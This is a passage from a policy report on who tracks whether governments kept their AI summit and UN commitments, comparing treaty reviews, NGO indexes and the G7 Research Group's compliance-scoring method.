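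The EU's member states may not contribute to the three required ratifications. According to a draft EU decision carried by EU Monitor, the Union has exclusive competence over the convention and only the Union should join. On that reading, the three ratifications have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Switzerland, the next summit host, has signed and is considering ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Iceland and Georgia among the other signatories that have yet to ratify. If enough of them ratified for the treaty to take effect in 2027, the first reports might not be due until 2029.

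Under the EU's approach, the Union would report for all its members together, including France, Germany and Italy, which are on every summit list. An NGO that wanted to expose a failure in Italy would therefore be shadowing an EU report, not an Italian one. China and India could not sign the treaty because it was open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and eleven other states that took part in drafting it. After it takes effect, other countries can join by invitation if every existing party consents. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed but are not parties, so the parties can only invite them to share information voluntarily, as the drafters encouraged.

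### The review of the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly has promised a single high-level meeting on the Compact, to "assess progress against its objectives". The UN Secretary-General will prepare a progress report for the meeting. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* scheduled data collection to begin at the end of June 2026. It also quotes the Assembly's promise that all stakeholders will have input and "meaningful participation". Before September 2027, the Assembly's president is due to appoint co-facilitators to lead talks on how the meeting will work. Outside groups are therefore officially invited to contribute, but states have yet to negotiate how.

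The review will cover the Compact as a whole, and the plan doesn't require each government to report on its own actions. Most of the reporting so far has come from UN agencies describing their own work. United Nations' *The Global Digital Compact*, a presentation on the first year, reports that more than 35 UN entities belong to a working group that leads on 13 milestones of the wider Pact for the Future and supports another 58. In August 2025, the ITU sent a working group of its governing council an account of its own contribution, according to CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation* (2025). Such accounts can help establish whether the UN has done what states asked of it, but they are of little use for checking whether individual governments, such as Brazil's or Singapore's, have met their own commitments.

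On 27 February 2026, member states met informally to share what they had done to turn the Pact's commitments into national action, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Speakers called for early preparation for the Pact's 2028 review and for civil society to keep up the momentum. Governments did not have to report on their progress or provide evidence of it. The Global Dialogue has not provided an official review either, since its first meeting ended with a summary of the discussion, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

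The World Summit on the Information Society shows that political promises can have a lasting review. It met in 2003 and 2005 and produced no treaty, yet the UN General Assembly was still following up its results two decades later. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* records that states asked the Secretary-General for a progress report every two years, submitted through a standing UN commission on science and technology. Outside groups can therefore time their own reports to a regular date and address them to a fixed institution. The AI summits could have had a similar arrangement if their hosts had assigned the follow-up to an existing body.

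### Using the human rights reviews that already exist

NGOs can use existing treaty reviews when a government's use of AI affects a right that a treaty protects. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the UN conventions on racial discrimination, women, children and people with disabilities among the sources of states' duties on equality in AI. Each convention has a treaty body that accepts shadow reports. A group with evidence that a welfare agency's algorithm treats disabled claimants unfairly could include that evidence in an ordinary shadow report to the disability committee. The committee on racial discrimination issued guidance on algorithmic profiling by police in 2020.

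Another official review is the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states question each other about their human rights records roughly every five years. NGOs can submit information beforehand. The review covers every UN member, including the United States and China, regardless of which treaties they have joined.

These reviews suit some AI commitments much better than others. A person who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm has a recognisable complaint under human rights law. It would be much harder to argue that a ministry violated somebody's rights by failing to propose a risk threshold. An NGO could argue that the missing threshold affects the right to life, but it would need to explain how this put people at risk, and a committee with a long backlog might not pursue the point.

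| Process | Who reports, and how often | Subject | Access for outside groups | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Nobody | None | No standard procedure for submissions | No review procedure |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states, "regularly", at UNESCO's request | Ethical principles for AI | Can use published readiness assessments as a baseline | Adopted in 2021; voluntary |
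| Council of Europe convention | Each party, within two years of joining and then periodically | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; excludes defence and most pre-release research | Cooperation with NGOs and possible public hearings; no guaranteed right to submit reports | 21 signatures; EU has ratified; no reports due yet |
| Global Digital Compact | UN Secretary-General, for one review in the 2027–28 session | Progress on the Compact as a whole | Input promised; form still to be negotiated | In preparation |
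| UN human rights treaty bodies | States that joined each treaty; at least every four years for torture | AI where it affects a treaty right | Accept shadow reports | Operating, with long delays |
| Universal Periodic Review | Every UN member, about every five years | AI where it affects human rights | Accepts written submissions | Operating |

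## Who outside government tracks these commitments?

No outside group appears to have published a country-by-country account of what governments did about their AI summit promises. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, has pledged to track those promises, but its tracker will not be public until spring 2027.

Existing trackers cover related topics. Volunteers at the University of Toronto check promises from the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies whose leaders meet every year. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US charity, grades countries on their AI policies. A watchdog group has graded the companies that made pledges in Seoul.

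### The volunteers in Toronto

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals founded in 1987, has reported every year since 1996 on whether the G7's members kept their summit promises. Since 2002 it has also published interim reports, timed to the handover of the G7 presidency. G7 promises are political commitments too, so the group works in much the same conditions as someone writing a shadow report on the AI summits.

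Its latest final report, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), came out on 10 June 2026 and runs to 671 pages. Leaders had made 148 commitments at Kananaskis, in Canada, a year earlier. The group chose 20 of them and used public documents, media reports and other open information to score how well each of the seven countries and the European Union had complied by 1 June 2026.

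Nobody funds the report directly, and volunteers do all the work. The group keeps the report separate from its other activities, which include conferences sponsored by outside institutions. It also invites corrections, keeps the senders' names confidential, and may change a score when new material turns up.

Using open sources keeps the work cheap and lets readers check it, but it gives an advantage to governments that publicise what they do. If a safety institute tested a model in confidence, an analyst in Toronto would have nothing to count. The Irish campaigners had testimony from women who had been inside the laundries, and public documents rarely contain evidence like that.

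Two of the 20 promises mention AI: one to sustain programmes that help small businesses adopt it, and one to use it in building secure and affordable energy systems. Another promise, to help developing countries close digital divides "in line with" the Global Digital Compact, loosely links the group's work to a UN agreement. A G7 member could do well on that promise by paying for internet cables while ignoring everything the Compact contains on AI.

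None of the 20 promises concerns model testing, risk thresholds or safety institutes. The group picks promises to reflect the breadth of the G7's agenda, which in 2025 also included wildfires, critical minerals and people smuggling. The G7's membership also limits coverage. Of the eight countries on every AI summit list, five are in the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and three are not (Australia, Singapore and South Korea).

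The G20 Research Group, also in Toronto, covers more of the relevant countries, including China, India and every country that appears on all the AI summit lists except Singapore. In November 2024 it published Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*. (This summit was the G20 leaders' meeting of September 2023, not the AI summit that India hosted in the same city in 2026.) The report examines nine promises. In the one about AI, the leaders committed to promoting international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI".

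The chapter on that promise is 85 pages long and finds that all 20 members fully complied. It's hard to see how a member could have failed. The evidence for Argentina begins with a seminar on web accessibility and AI that it organised with a regional telecommunications body. It also includes the first UN resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024 without a vote, so its adoption reveals little about Argentina's own position. The resolution is also itself a promise, and the analysts counted it as proof that Argentina had kept another one without asking what Argentina then did about it.

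### Indexes that grade countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which Marc Rotenberg founded and runs, has published an index of national AI policies every year since 2021. The first edition covered 30 countries, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), and the 2026 edition covers 90. Presenting the new edition in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, Rotenberg (2026) reported that it has 1,739 pages and 1,483 contributors. Many of the contributors trained in CAIDP's own policy course. CAIDP is funded at least partly by tax-deductible donations.

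The contributors use laws, official documents and records of government action to rate each country on 12 metrics, then sort the countries into five tiers. Several metrics cover international promises. A country gets credit for endorsing the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and separate credit for carrying them out. Another metric covers whether it has implemented UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, and another whether it has endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Other metrics cover whether the country has an independent AI agency and whether it lets the public take part in making policy. None of the 12 covers an AI summit declaration or a General Assembly resolution on AI.

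CAIDP can rate a country on the UNESCO Recommendation even if its government never reports to UNESCO, which can fill a gap in the official process. CAIDP's evidence may be thin, though. Its list of 2024 developments included the many countries that had carried out UNESCO's readiness assessment. CAIDP treated this as a sign of progress on the Recommendation, although the assessment measures readiness rather than compliance.

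A single grade also mixes kept promises with policies that CAIDP likes. The United Kingdom is in the top tier, and Rotenberg lists its safety institute and its hosting of the first AI summit among its strengths. Creating the institute carried out something ministers had announced, but hosting a summit does not show that Britain did what it promised there. The United States fell to the third tier, which Rotenberg attributes partly to its withdrawal from international commitments and partly to President Trump's cancellation of President Biden's executive order on AI. A government can drop its predecessor's domestic policy without breaking a commitment to other countries, so a shadow report would have to separate the two.

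Some of the facts in the presentation need checking. It lists 45 signatories to the AI treaty, while the Council of Europe counted 21 signatures in September 2026, probably because CAIDP counts each EU member state separately, although the EU signed on behalf of them all. One slide describes Canada's AI bill as "in progress", and another says it failed in parliament. These slips may not appear in the index itself, but in an NGO's shadow report they would give a government delegation an easy way to avoid discussing the report's substance.

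CAIDP is also a campaigner. It helped draft the Council of Europe's treaty and campaigned for it, and its index now rewards countries that endorse the treaty. It also has a stake in the UN's work. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, a Tech Policy Press article, that CAIDP had proposed an international AI panel to a UN advisory body, whose report helped bring about the Scientific Panel.

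Most groups that write shadow reports also campaign. In the human rights system, a committee addresses this by weighing their evidence against the government's, but CAIDP's readers have to weigh the evidence themselves. They can at least start with the index's more than 8,500 citations. A researcher would probably learn more from its country chapters than from its tiers.

Other indexes are less directly related to the summit promises. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) scores 40 countries on their capacity to govern AI, including how developed their AI sectors are. The Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries, and its second edition found that commitments were spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. That finding is a useful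 warning about promises in general, but it can't establish whether a country such as Japan or Kenya kept a particular one. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) released an official index of how governments are carrying out its own AI recommendation, so outside groups tracking that recommendation now have an official account to compare with their own.

### Measuring a summit against public priorities

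Before the Paris summit, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, helped run a consultation of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. Its partners were the online consultation platform Make.org, two French academic institutes and the French Digital Council, which advises the French government. They worked with the summit itself, so the consultation was not wholly independent of the host.

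The Future Society led the consultation's expert part, which drew on universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations across five continents. The consultation produced five priorities: AI governance that includes civil society and poorer countries, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability, and AI in the public interest. Participants' specific proposals included a public leaderboard of energy-efficient AI and a report card on whether companies kept their commitments.

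Anyone can compare the results of the Paris summit with this list to see how far the summit followed public priorities. The comparison would not show whether governments kept their commitments, because they had not promised to follow those priorities. If no leaderboard appeared, for example, France would have disappointed the people it consulted without breaking a commitment. A government could also sign a text that contains everything the public asked for and then do nothing about it.

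The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) published a follow-up survey in April 2025 that built on the consultation and a side event at the summit. The survey lists AI risk thresholds and companies' accountability for their commitments among the main concerns the consultation identified. So there was some demand for follow-up on issues left unresolved at Seoul, even though the exercise was not designed to provide it.

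### Partnership on AI's planned tracker

Partnership on AI has made the only pledge that covers the whole summit series. In *Building Momentum*, published just after the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it promised to state clearly what governments and others had agreed at each of the four summits, and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit.

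On 6 July, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects. The Global AI Progress Hub will be an online platform where organisations document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess this material. The early contributors named in the announcement include BBC StoryWorks, part of the BBC, and a series on AI for middle powers at New America, a US think tank, but no governments.

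The July plan is looser than the February pledge. According to Partnership on AI, the hub will "begin to track actions emerging from international summits and other forums". If 27 governments promise to propose risk thresholds and none does, a list of actions will not show the failure. To catch it, the hub would have to list the commitments in each declaration and mark those that nobody had acted on.

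The other difficulty is that participants describe their own work, so the hub would be like a treaty body that received only states' own reports. Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, said when announcing the hub that the field lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. She is right about the need, but the announcement does not specify who would verify the entries.

Partnership on AI describes the annual report as independent, with a method guided by people from many sectors, but the organisation's partners are helping to fund the work. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists the AI developer DeepMind and the bank Capital One as partners, alongside Chatham House, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy and Technology. DeepMind belongs to Google, which signed the companies' commitments in Seoul. If the tracker covers those commitments, Partnership on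 AI will be judging the conduct of a partner that may also fund the work.

The conflict is less direct where governments are concerned, although Partnership on AI works closely with them and Finlay co-led a session of the Global Dialogue. An organisation that advises the next summit's hosts may not want to embarrass them just before the summit. Partnership on AI could ease these worries by publishing the evidence behind each entry, letting outsiders challenge it, and keeping its assessors separate from its fundraising. The Toronto volunteers, who have no budget, already take most of these precautions.

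### The companies' pledges get more attention

Companies, not governments, made the best-monitored promise from any of the summits. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to show how they were managing severe risks from frontier AI "by publishing a safety framework" before the Paris summit. When the deadline passed in February 2025, a watchdog called The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded each company. According to the ITU's summary of the grades, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

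The Midas Project (2025) said in its own announcement that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. That fits the ITU's count, in which ten of the 16 were less than fully compliant. The figures describe early 2025, and companies may have published or revised their policies since.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a simpler record, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the safety policies that companies have published. Meta is on this list, and The Midas Project also criticised it. Both are possible because a company can publish a policy that omits some of what it promised to include. Counting published policies would not reveal these omissions.

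In Seoul, ministers set the same deadline for their proposals on risk thresholds, but nobody built a similar tracker for them. This may be partly because the companies' promise was easier to check. Each company had to produce its own document, so a missing one was obvious. The ministers promised to work together and with others, so an outsider would have to find out what each of the 27 countries had contributed. Outside groups were also further from the governments' discussions. At Bletchley, three people represented civil society at the summit table, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. One was the institute's director, Amba Kak, who praised the promises on testing but warned that a handful of private companies could become even more dominant.

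Policy groups have asked for follow-up on governments' promises and have sometimes attempted a little of it themselves. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, included a one-page analysis of progress since Bletchley in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024), written for the Paris summit. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summits' credibility depended on fulfilling the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It wanted progress updates on the network of safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report (a scientific review that began at Bletchley) and the companies' safety frameworks, which were the only one of the three to get a public tracker with grades.

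### What nobody monitors

The grid below shows which trackers cover each of the main promises. "Pledged" means that Partnership on AI has said it will cover the promise but has not yet opened its tracker to the public. "Unclear" means that the promise may or may not be among the "other forums" Partnership on AI refers to.

Every promise that governments made at the AI summits has only the entry "Pledged". Some of these promises would be simple to check. The Paris statement, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, reaffirmed a commitment to start the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and anyone can confirm that both now exist. Others would take more work, because a tracker would first have to decide what a government must do to keep a promise to "support" a research network.

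The UN resolutions are in a worse position, since no outside group has clearly offered to track them. The think tank CFG asked the Global Dialogue to commit to follow-up before its next session, in New York in May 2027, including a reporting line to the UN's human rights office and two other UN agencies. That would create an official review, but outsiders would still need to check it. There is also more to track, since the Secretary-General announced four initiatives in July 2026, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI, as Hickok and colleagues report.

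Coverage is best for texts that predate the summits or are separate from them, such as the OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. National groups may be tracking individual promises in their own countries without calling it shadow reporting, so an empty cell means only that none of the trackers named here tracks that commitment.

| Promise | G7 and G20 Research Groups | CAIDP index | The Midas Project and METR | Partnership on AI |
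|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: support a research network; test new models with companies | No | No | No | Pledged |
| Seoul leaders: back the creation or expansion of safety institutes | No | No | No | Pledged |
| Seoul ministers: develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | No | No | No | Pledged |
| Seoul companies: publish safety frameworks before Paris | No | No | Yes | Pledged |
| Paris: start the UN Panel and Dialogue; address risks to information | No | No | No | Pledged |
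| New Delhi: voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks | No | No | No | Pledged |
| General Assembly resolutions on safe AI and on AI capacity | First resolution used as evidence for a G20 promise, not checked itself | No | No | Unclear |
| Global Digital Compact | Indirectly, through one G7 promise on digital divides | No | No | Unclear |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Yes, in one of 12 metrics | No | Unclear |
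| Council of Europe AI treaty | No | Whether a country has endorsed it | No | Unclear |
| OECD AI principles | No | Yes, both endorsement and implementation | No | Unclear |
| AI promises at G7 and G20 summits | A selection | No | No | Unclear |

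## How is a vague promise turned into a compliance score?

In June 2024, G7 leaders promised efforts to "ensure" that AI promotes inclusion and equal opportunities at work. A year later, volunteers at the G7 Research Group in Toronto scored the members' compliance at 94 per cent. The leaders had set no target or deadline and had not defined success, so the volunteers had to decide all of that themselves. Anyone scoring the AI summit promises would have to make the same decisions.

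### From a sentence to a number

The group uses the *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) from the Global Governance Program at the same Toronto college.

Analysts first identify the commitments in the summit documents. A commitment must be a collective promise of future action, precise enough to measure, and politically binding. Whether a clause qualifies often depends on its verb. "Pledge" and "agree" count, "encourage" and "support" count only sometimes, and "welcome" and "urge" do not. By this test, a clause of the New Delhi Declaration in which governments "take note of" a charter would probably not be a commitment. Analysts also split compound sentences, so a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and alternative energy becomes two commitments. They then choose as many commitments as they have enough people to score.

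Next they define the words of each promise, mostly using dictionaries, and set the period they will assess. This runs from the end of one summit to the start of the next, though in practice it closes a few weeks early so the report can come out before the leaders meet. Earlier action usually doesn't count. The main exception is when a member had already done everything it promised, such as ratifying a named treaty. That member gets full marks as long as it doesn't backtrack.

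The analysts also have to decide what counts as action. The manual ranks government actions by depth, from a minister repeating the promise in a speech, through assigning staff and money, to passing laws and enforcing them. For each promise, the group writes guidelines that turn this general scale into specific requirements.

Analysts use only online sources as evidence, starting with government press releases, then international organisations and major news outlets. If they find nothing, they list where they looked and give the member the lowest score.

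A member government scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. It can also score 0 if its constitution prevents it from complying. The group averages the members' scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. Finally, the group invites corrections, first on the interim report and then on the final one.

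Under the manual, a government should make a deliberate effort to keep its promise, but nobody has to strictly prove that the summit caused it to act. Even a government that fulfils a promise by chance may get credit. A high score therefore means that governments acted consistently with their promises, which they might have done without the summit.

### The promise about AI at work

The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) shows how the steps worked for the promise on AI and jobs. The analysts took "work" to mean paid employment and "inclusive" to cover gender, race, social class and differences in wealth between countries.

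To score +1, a member needed at least four "strong" actions towards inclusive and equal opportunities. Examples included retraining workers, funding research on how AI will change jobs, teaching AI skills to marginalised groups, and leading international summits on AI and work. Attending a meeting, consulting unions or voicing support was a "weak" action. A member scored 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones. It scored −1 for doing less than that or for contradicting the promise, for example by cancelling one of these programmes. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion would also score −1.

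Seven of the eight members, counting the European Union, scored +1, and France scored 0. The average is 7 divided by 8, or 0.875, which converts to 93.75 per cent and rounds to 94.

The leaders' sentence gives no basis for the number four. If the group had asked for six strong actions, some members might have dropped to 0. If three had dropped, the average would have been 0.5 and the published figure 75 per cent, even though no government would have acted differently.

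The French score is debatable. The evidence for France includes hosting the Paris AI summit, with a strand on the future of work, and a planned AI training module for finance ministry staff. It also includes €400,000 for a firm's AI workshop that would create about 30 jobs, and a partnership between a national research institute and a university to develop digital skills. The guidelines list leading summits, retraining, supporting AI jobs and working with universities as examples of strong action, so a generous reader could count four. The analyst found only "a few" and cited the lack of significant funding or legal reform, neither of which the guidelines require.

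Germany got +1 on evidence that doesn't look much stronger than France's. It put €8.3 million of federal and state money into a centre that helps medium-sized companies use AI, hosted a conference on AI and labour markets with the OECD, held a national digital summit and signed a research agreement with Slovenia. Germany spent more than France spent on the workshop, but the link to equal opportunities is no clearer.

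The American score is harder to defend. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and in April it replaced a memorandum on how federal agencies should manage AI's risks. The analyst listed both and still gave +1, reasoning that neither directly undermined equal opportunities at work and that other programmes remained in place. President Trump had also signed an order that April to expand AI education and apprenticeships. But under the guidelines, cancelling relevant programmes may count as contrary action, so a score of −1 would also have been reasonable. It would have cut the result to 81 per cent.

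| Scenario | Members at +1 | Members at 0 | Members at −1 | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.875 | 94% |
| France raised to +1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 100% |
| United States lowered to −1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | 81% |
| Three more members lowered to 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +0.50 | 75% |

The method can detect a change of policy. The American score across all 20 promises that Rudolph and MacKellar covered fell from 95 per cent in the interim report, which covered the period to December 2024, to 75 per cent in the final report. But the group's overall score on AI at work rose from 88 to 94 per cent over the same months.

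### The promises of 2025

In June 2026 van Nieuwstadt and Goheen published scores for the two AI promises they had selected from the following year's summit, at Kananaskis, one on small firms and one on energy. Both scored +0.75, or 88 per cent. Japan and the United States only partly complied on small firms, and Japan and the United Kingdom only partly complied on energy. All the other members got full marks. (These figures come from the report's table of scores by member. Its written summary differs from the table in places, for example on border management.)

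Both results were above the 80 per cent average for the 20 promises. The lowest, 31 per cent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. No member fully complied with it, and three got −1. Every member got full marks on the promise that they were "determined to enhance border management and enforcement".

The roadmap would either exist or not, whereas almost any new border programme could count as enhancement. The contrast suggests that governments could raise their scores by making vaguer promises, though two promises can't establish a pattern and minerals may have been a harder subject. The Seoul ministers' promise to develop proposals on risk thresholds looks more like the roadmap than the border pledge, so a fair scorer would need to avoid making those ministers look worse than leaders who had promised less.

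### Thirty yes-or-no questions

A study of companies used a more detailed scoring method. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions.

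The questions came from the wording of the commitments. For instance, a general promise about AI's risks to society became separate questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Each question had its own test. To pass the trust and safety question, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

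The researchers answered 30 questions about each of 16 companies, for a total of 480 answers. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and released a justification for every answer. On average, companies passed 53 per cent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run it. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure can be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks on the three questions, so the average can't exceed 21 per cent.

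The scores of 94 and 53 per cent were calculated differently, so they don't show that governments keep their promises better than companies do. The Toronto scale counts partial compliance as 50 per cent, so a G7 whose members had each taken a single strong action would score 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only for the questions it passed. If the Toronto group reported only the share of members that fully complied, the promise on AI at work would score 88 per cent, and the two from 2025 would score 75 per cent each.

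The main advantage of the 30 questions is that readers can see what is missing. OpenAI failed five of them, including one on detecting insider threats, and could respond to each. It is harder for France to know what would have earned it another point.

Scores on narrow questions can still mislead if the questions don't apply to everyone. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images got the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Anyone scoring the summit promises would face the same problem with countries that have no frontier AI developers to supervise. Marking those countries "not applicable" would be better than giving them full marks.

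### Activity and results

A government can get full marks on AI at work without any worker being better off, because the group counts programmes, funding and meetings and doesn't check whether women or rural workers found jobs as a result. The group defines "ensure" as "to make something certain to happen", but four programmes cannot guarantee a result.

The Global Governance Program treats results as a separate question, to ask once compliance is known. This is reasonable because a ministry controls its budget but not whom companies hire, and a retraining scheme may take years to show results, while the scoring period lasts about a year. Some promises are also only about effort. For example, the leaders promised to sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms, so it makes sense to check whether they did.

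This defence is less convincing when governments promise a result, as they did about work. The manual proposes estimating a summit's potential impact by multiplying each member's score by the size of its economy. That gives larger economies more weight, but it still doesn't measure what happened to people.

A simpler improvement would be to print an outcome figure beside the score. Such figures already exist for small firms. According to the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), 28.2 per cent of medium-sized German companies used AI, compared with 16.9 per cent of small ones. Germany got full marks for its programmes, and readers could check later surveys to see whether the gap had narrowed, though they would still not know whether the programmes were responsible. The figures would also be a poor basis for ranking countries, because the national surveys use different methods.

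### Which promises get a score

The research group scored 20 of the 148 promises from 2025 and 20 of the 469 from 2024. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, by the group's legal adviser, Scott, counts 332 G7 commitments on digital technology since the summits began. Of these, 70 were made in 2025, and about two-thirds of those 70 concerned AI. Scott puts average compliance on these subjects at 74 per cent, but that average covers only 22 scored commitments.

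The Toronto group's volunteers can't score every commitment, so they select some using criteria that include importance, a balance between subjects and a fair share for each summit document. Digital technology accounted for 47 per cent of the 2025 commitments but only six of the 20 (30 per cent) that the group scored. None of the 20 concerned frontier AI safety, so the two scores of 88 per cent don't measure whether governments tested dangerous models or prepared for accidents.

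The criteria may also favour promises that are easy to keep or check. Once the more important considerations have been met, the manual lets selectors consider whether reliable information is available, whether members could comply within a year, and whether scoring guidelines exist or would be easy to write. These are sensible ways to save volunteers' time, but they put promises about frontier AI at a disadvantage, because governments do much of that work in confidence and it may take longer than a year.

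Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring all eight White House commitments. A shadow reporter could probably score every promise in a single summit declaration, since these declarations are much shorter than the G7's output. If there weren't time to score them all, it would be better to publish the full list and mark some promises as unscored than to present an average of the scored ones as if it covered every promise.

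### Evidence that governments publish

Both methods treat a lack of public evidence as failure. Toronto scores it −1, the same as acting against the promise. According to the manual, patchy information probably lowers some members' scores. Japan came last in 2025, with an average of 65 per cent, but that score alone doesn't show whether it did less than the others or did things the analysts couldn't find.

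Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish information. A company could have kept the other seven in private, and it might have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. They answer that a company that makes a public promise should be willing to show how it has kept it, and can raise its score by disclosing more. They also point out that at least one company passed each of the three questions on securing weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

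That answer works at least as well for governments, which owe the public an account of what they do. But it doesn't justify giving silence the same score as a broken promise. A separate "no evidence found" category would distinguish governments that had broken a promise from those that had merely failed to report on it.

Relying on official sources can also make governments look better than they are. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists what G7 members are doing about their promises to small firms, beginning with $174 million over three years for Canadian programmes. Such a list is a convenient starting point, but governments chose its contents and had little reason to mention a scheme that had closed. Under the manual, analysts should look for proof that governments have spent the money they announced. Analysts who find none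 may still count the money if they explain why the government is likely to spend it in time.

### When scorers disagree

Two of the researchers on the White House study answered all 480 questions independently. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls substantial agreement. The questions had only two possible answers, each given about equally often, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, even with detailed questions and the same documents.

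All four researchers discussed the remaining 117 answers until they agreed. This produces a final score, but another team might well have reached a different one. Publishing the rate of disagreement at least lets readers judge how much to trust small differences between companies.

The Toronto group's guidelines leave more to judgement. An analyst must decide whether an action is strong or weak, whether it promotes inclusion, and whether a later decision cancels it out. One person signs each member's section, and different people signed the French and German ones. Lead analysts and editors oversee the work, and anyone can challenge a score, but readers see only the result. If two people had scored each member separately, the group could have reported whether their scores for France matched.

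Scoring is especially hard when a company or government acts both for and against a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. To treat every company alike, they credited any step in line with a commitment. The Toronto guidelines are stricter as written, since contrary action can lead to a score of −1, but the American case shows that the score depends heavily on what the analyst regards as contrary. A shadow report could list helpful and harmful actions separately before giving a score, so that readers see both.

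Wang and colleagues trace much of their disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which no scoring method can fully fix. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also suggest that companies report six months after signing on what they have done. Governments could report on their own actions at the next AI summit, which would leave outsiders much less to interpret.

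## Did governments keep the promises they made at the AI summits?

Governments mostly kept the summit promises that were easy to keep. They met again, backed a shared scientific report and started the two UN bodies they had promised. They did less about dangerous models. Britain has tested many models before release, but only when developers allowed it. The shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul do not appear to exist.

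Each verdict below is based on the promise as governments worded it and on public evidence up to early December 2026. A promise counts as "impossible to check" if almost nothing a government did could break it.

| Summit | What governments said they would do | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Meet again in 2024 | Did a second summit take place that year? | Kept |
| Bletchley | Support shared research on frontier AI safety | Did a joint scientific report appear? | Kept |
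| Bletchley | Work with companies to test new models before release | Did government testers get access in time? | Partly kept by the UK; other countries need separate checks |
| Seoul, leaders | Back the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes | Do more institutes exist? | Kept |
| Seoul, ministers | Advance further scientific reports on AI risk | Did more reports follow? | Kept |
| Seoul, ministers | Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals before Paris | Was there a joint proposal by 10 February 2025? | Not kept |
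| Paris | Start the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Do both exist? | Kept |
| Paris | Keep addressing AI's risks to information | None that a government could clearly fail | Impossible to check |
| New Delhi | "Take note of" or "recognize" voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks | None beyond endorsing the text | Impossible to check |

### Another summit and a scientific report

At Bletchley, governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul in May that year. The promise was easy to make, but keeping it mattered because without a second summit, nobody would have had an occasion to ask about the first.

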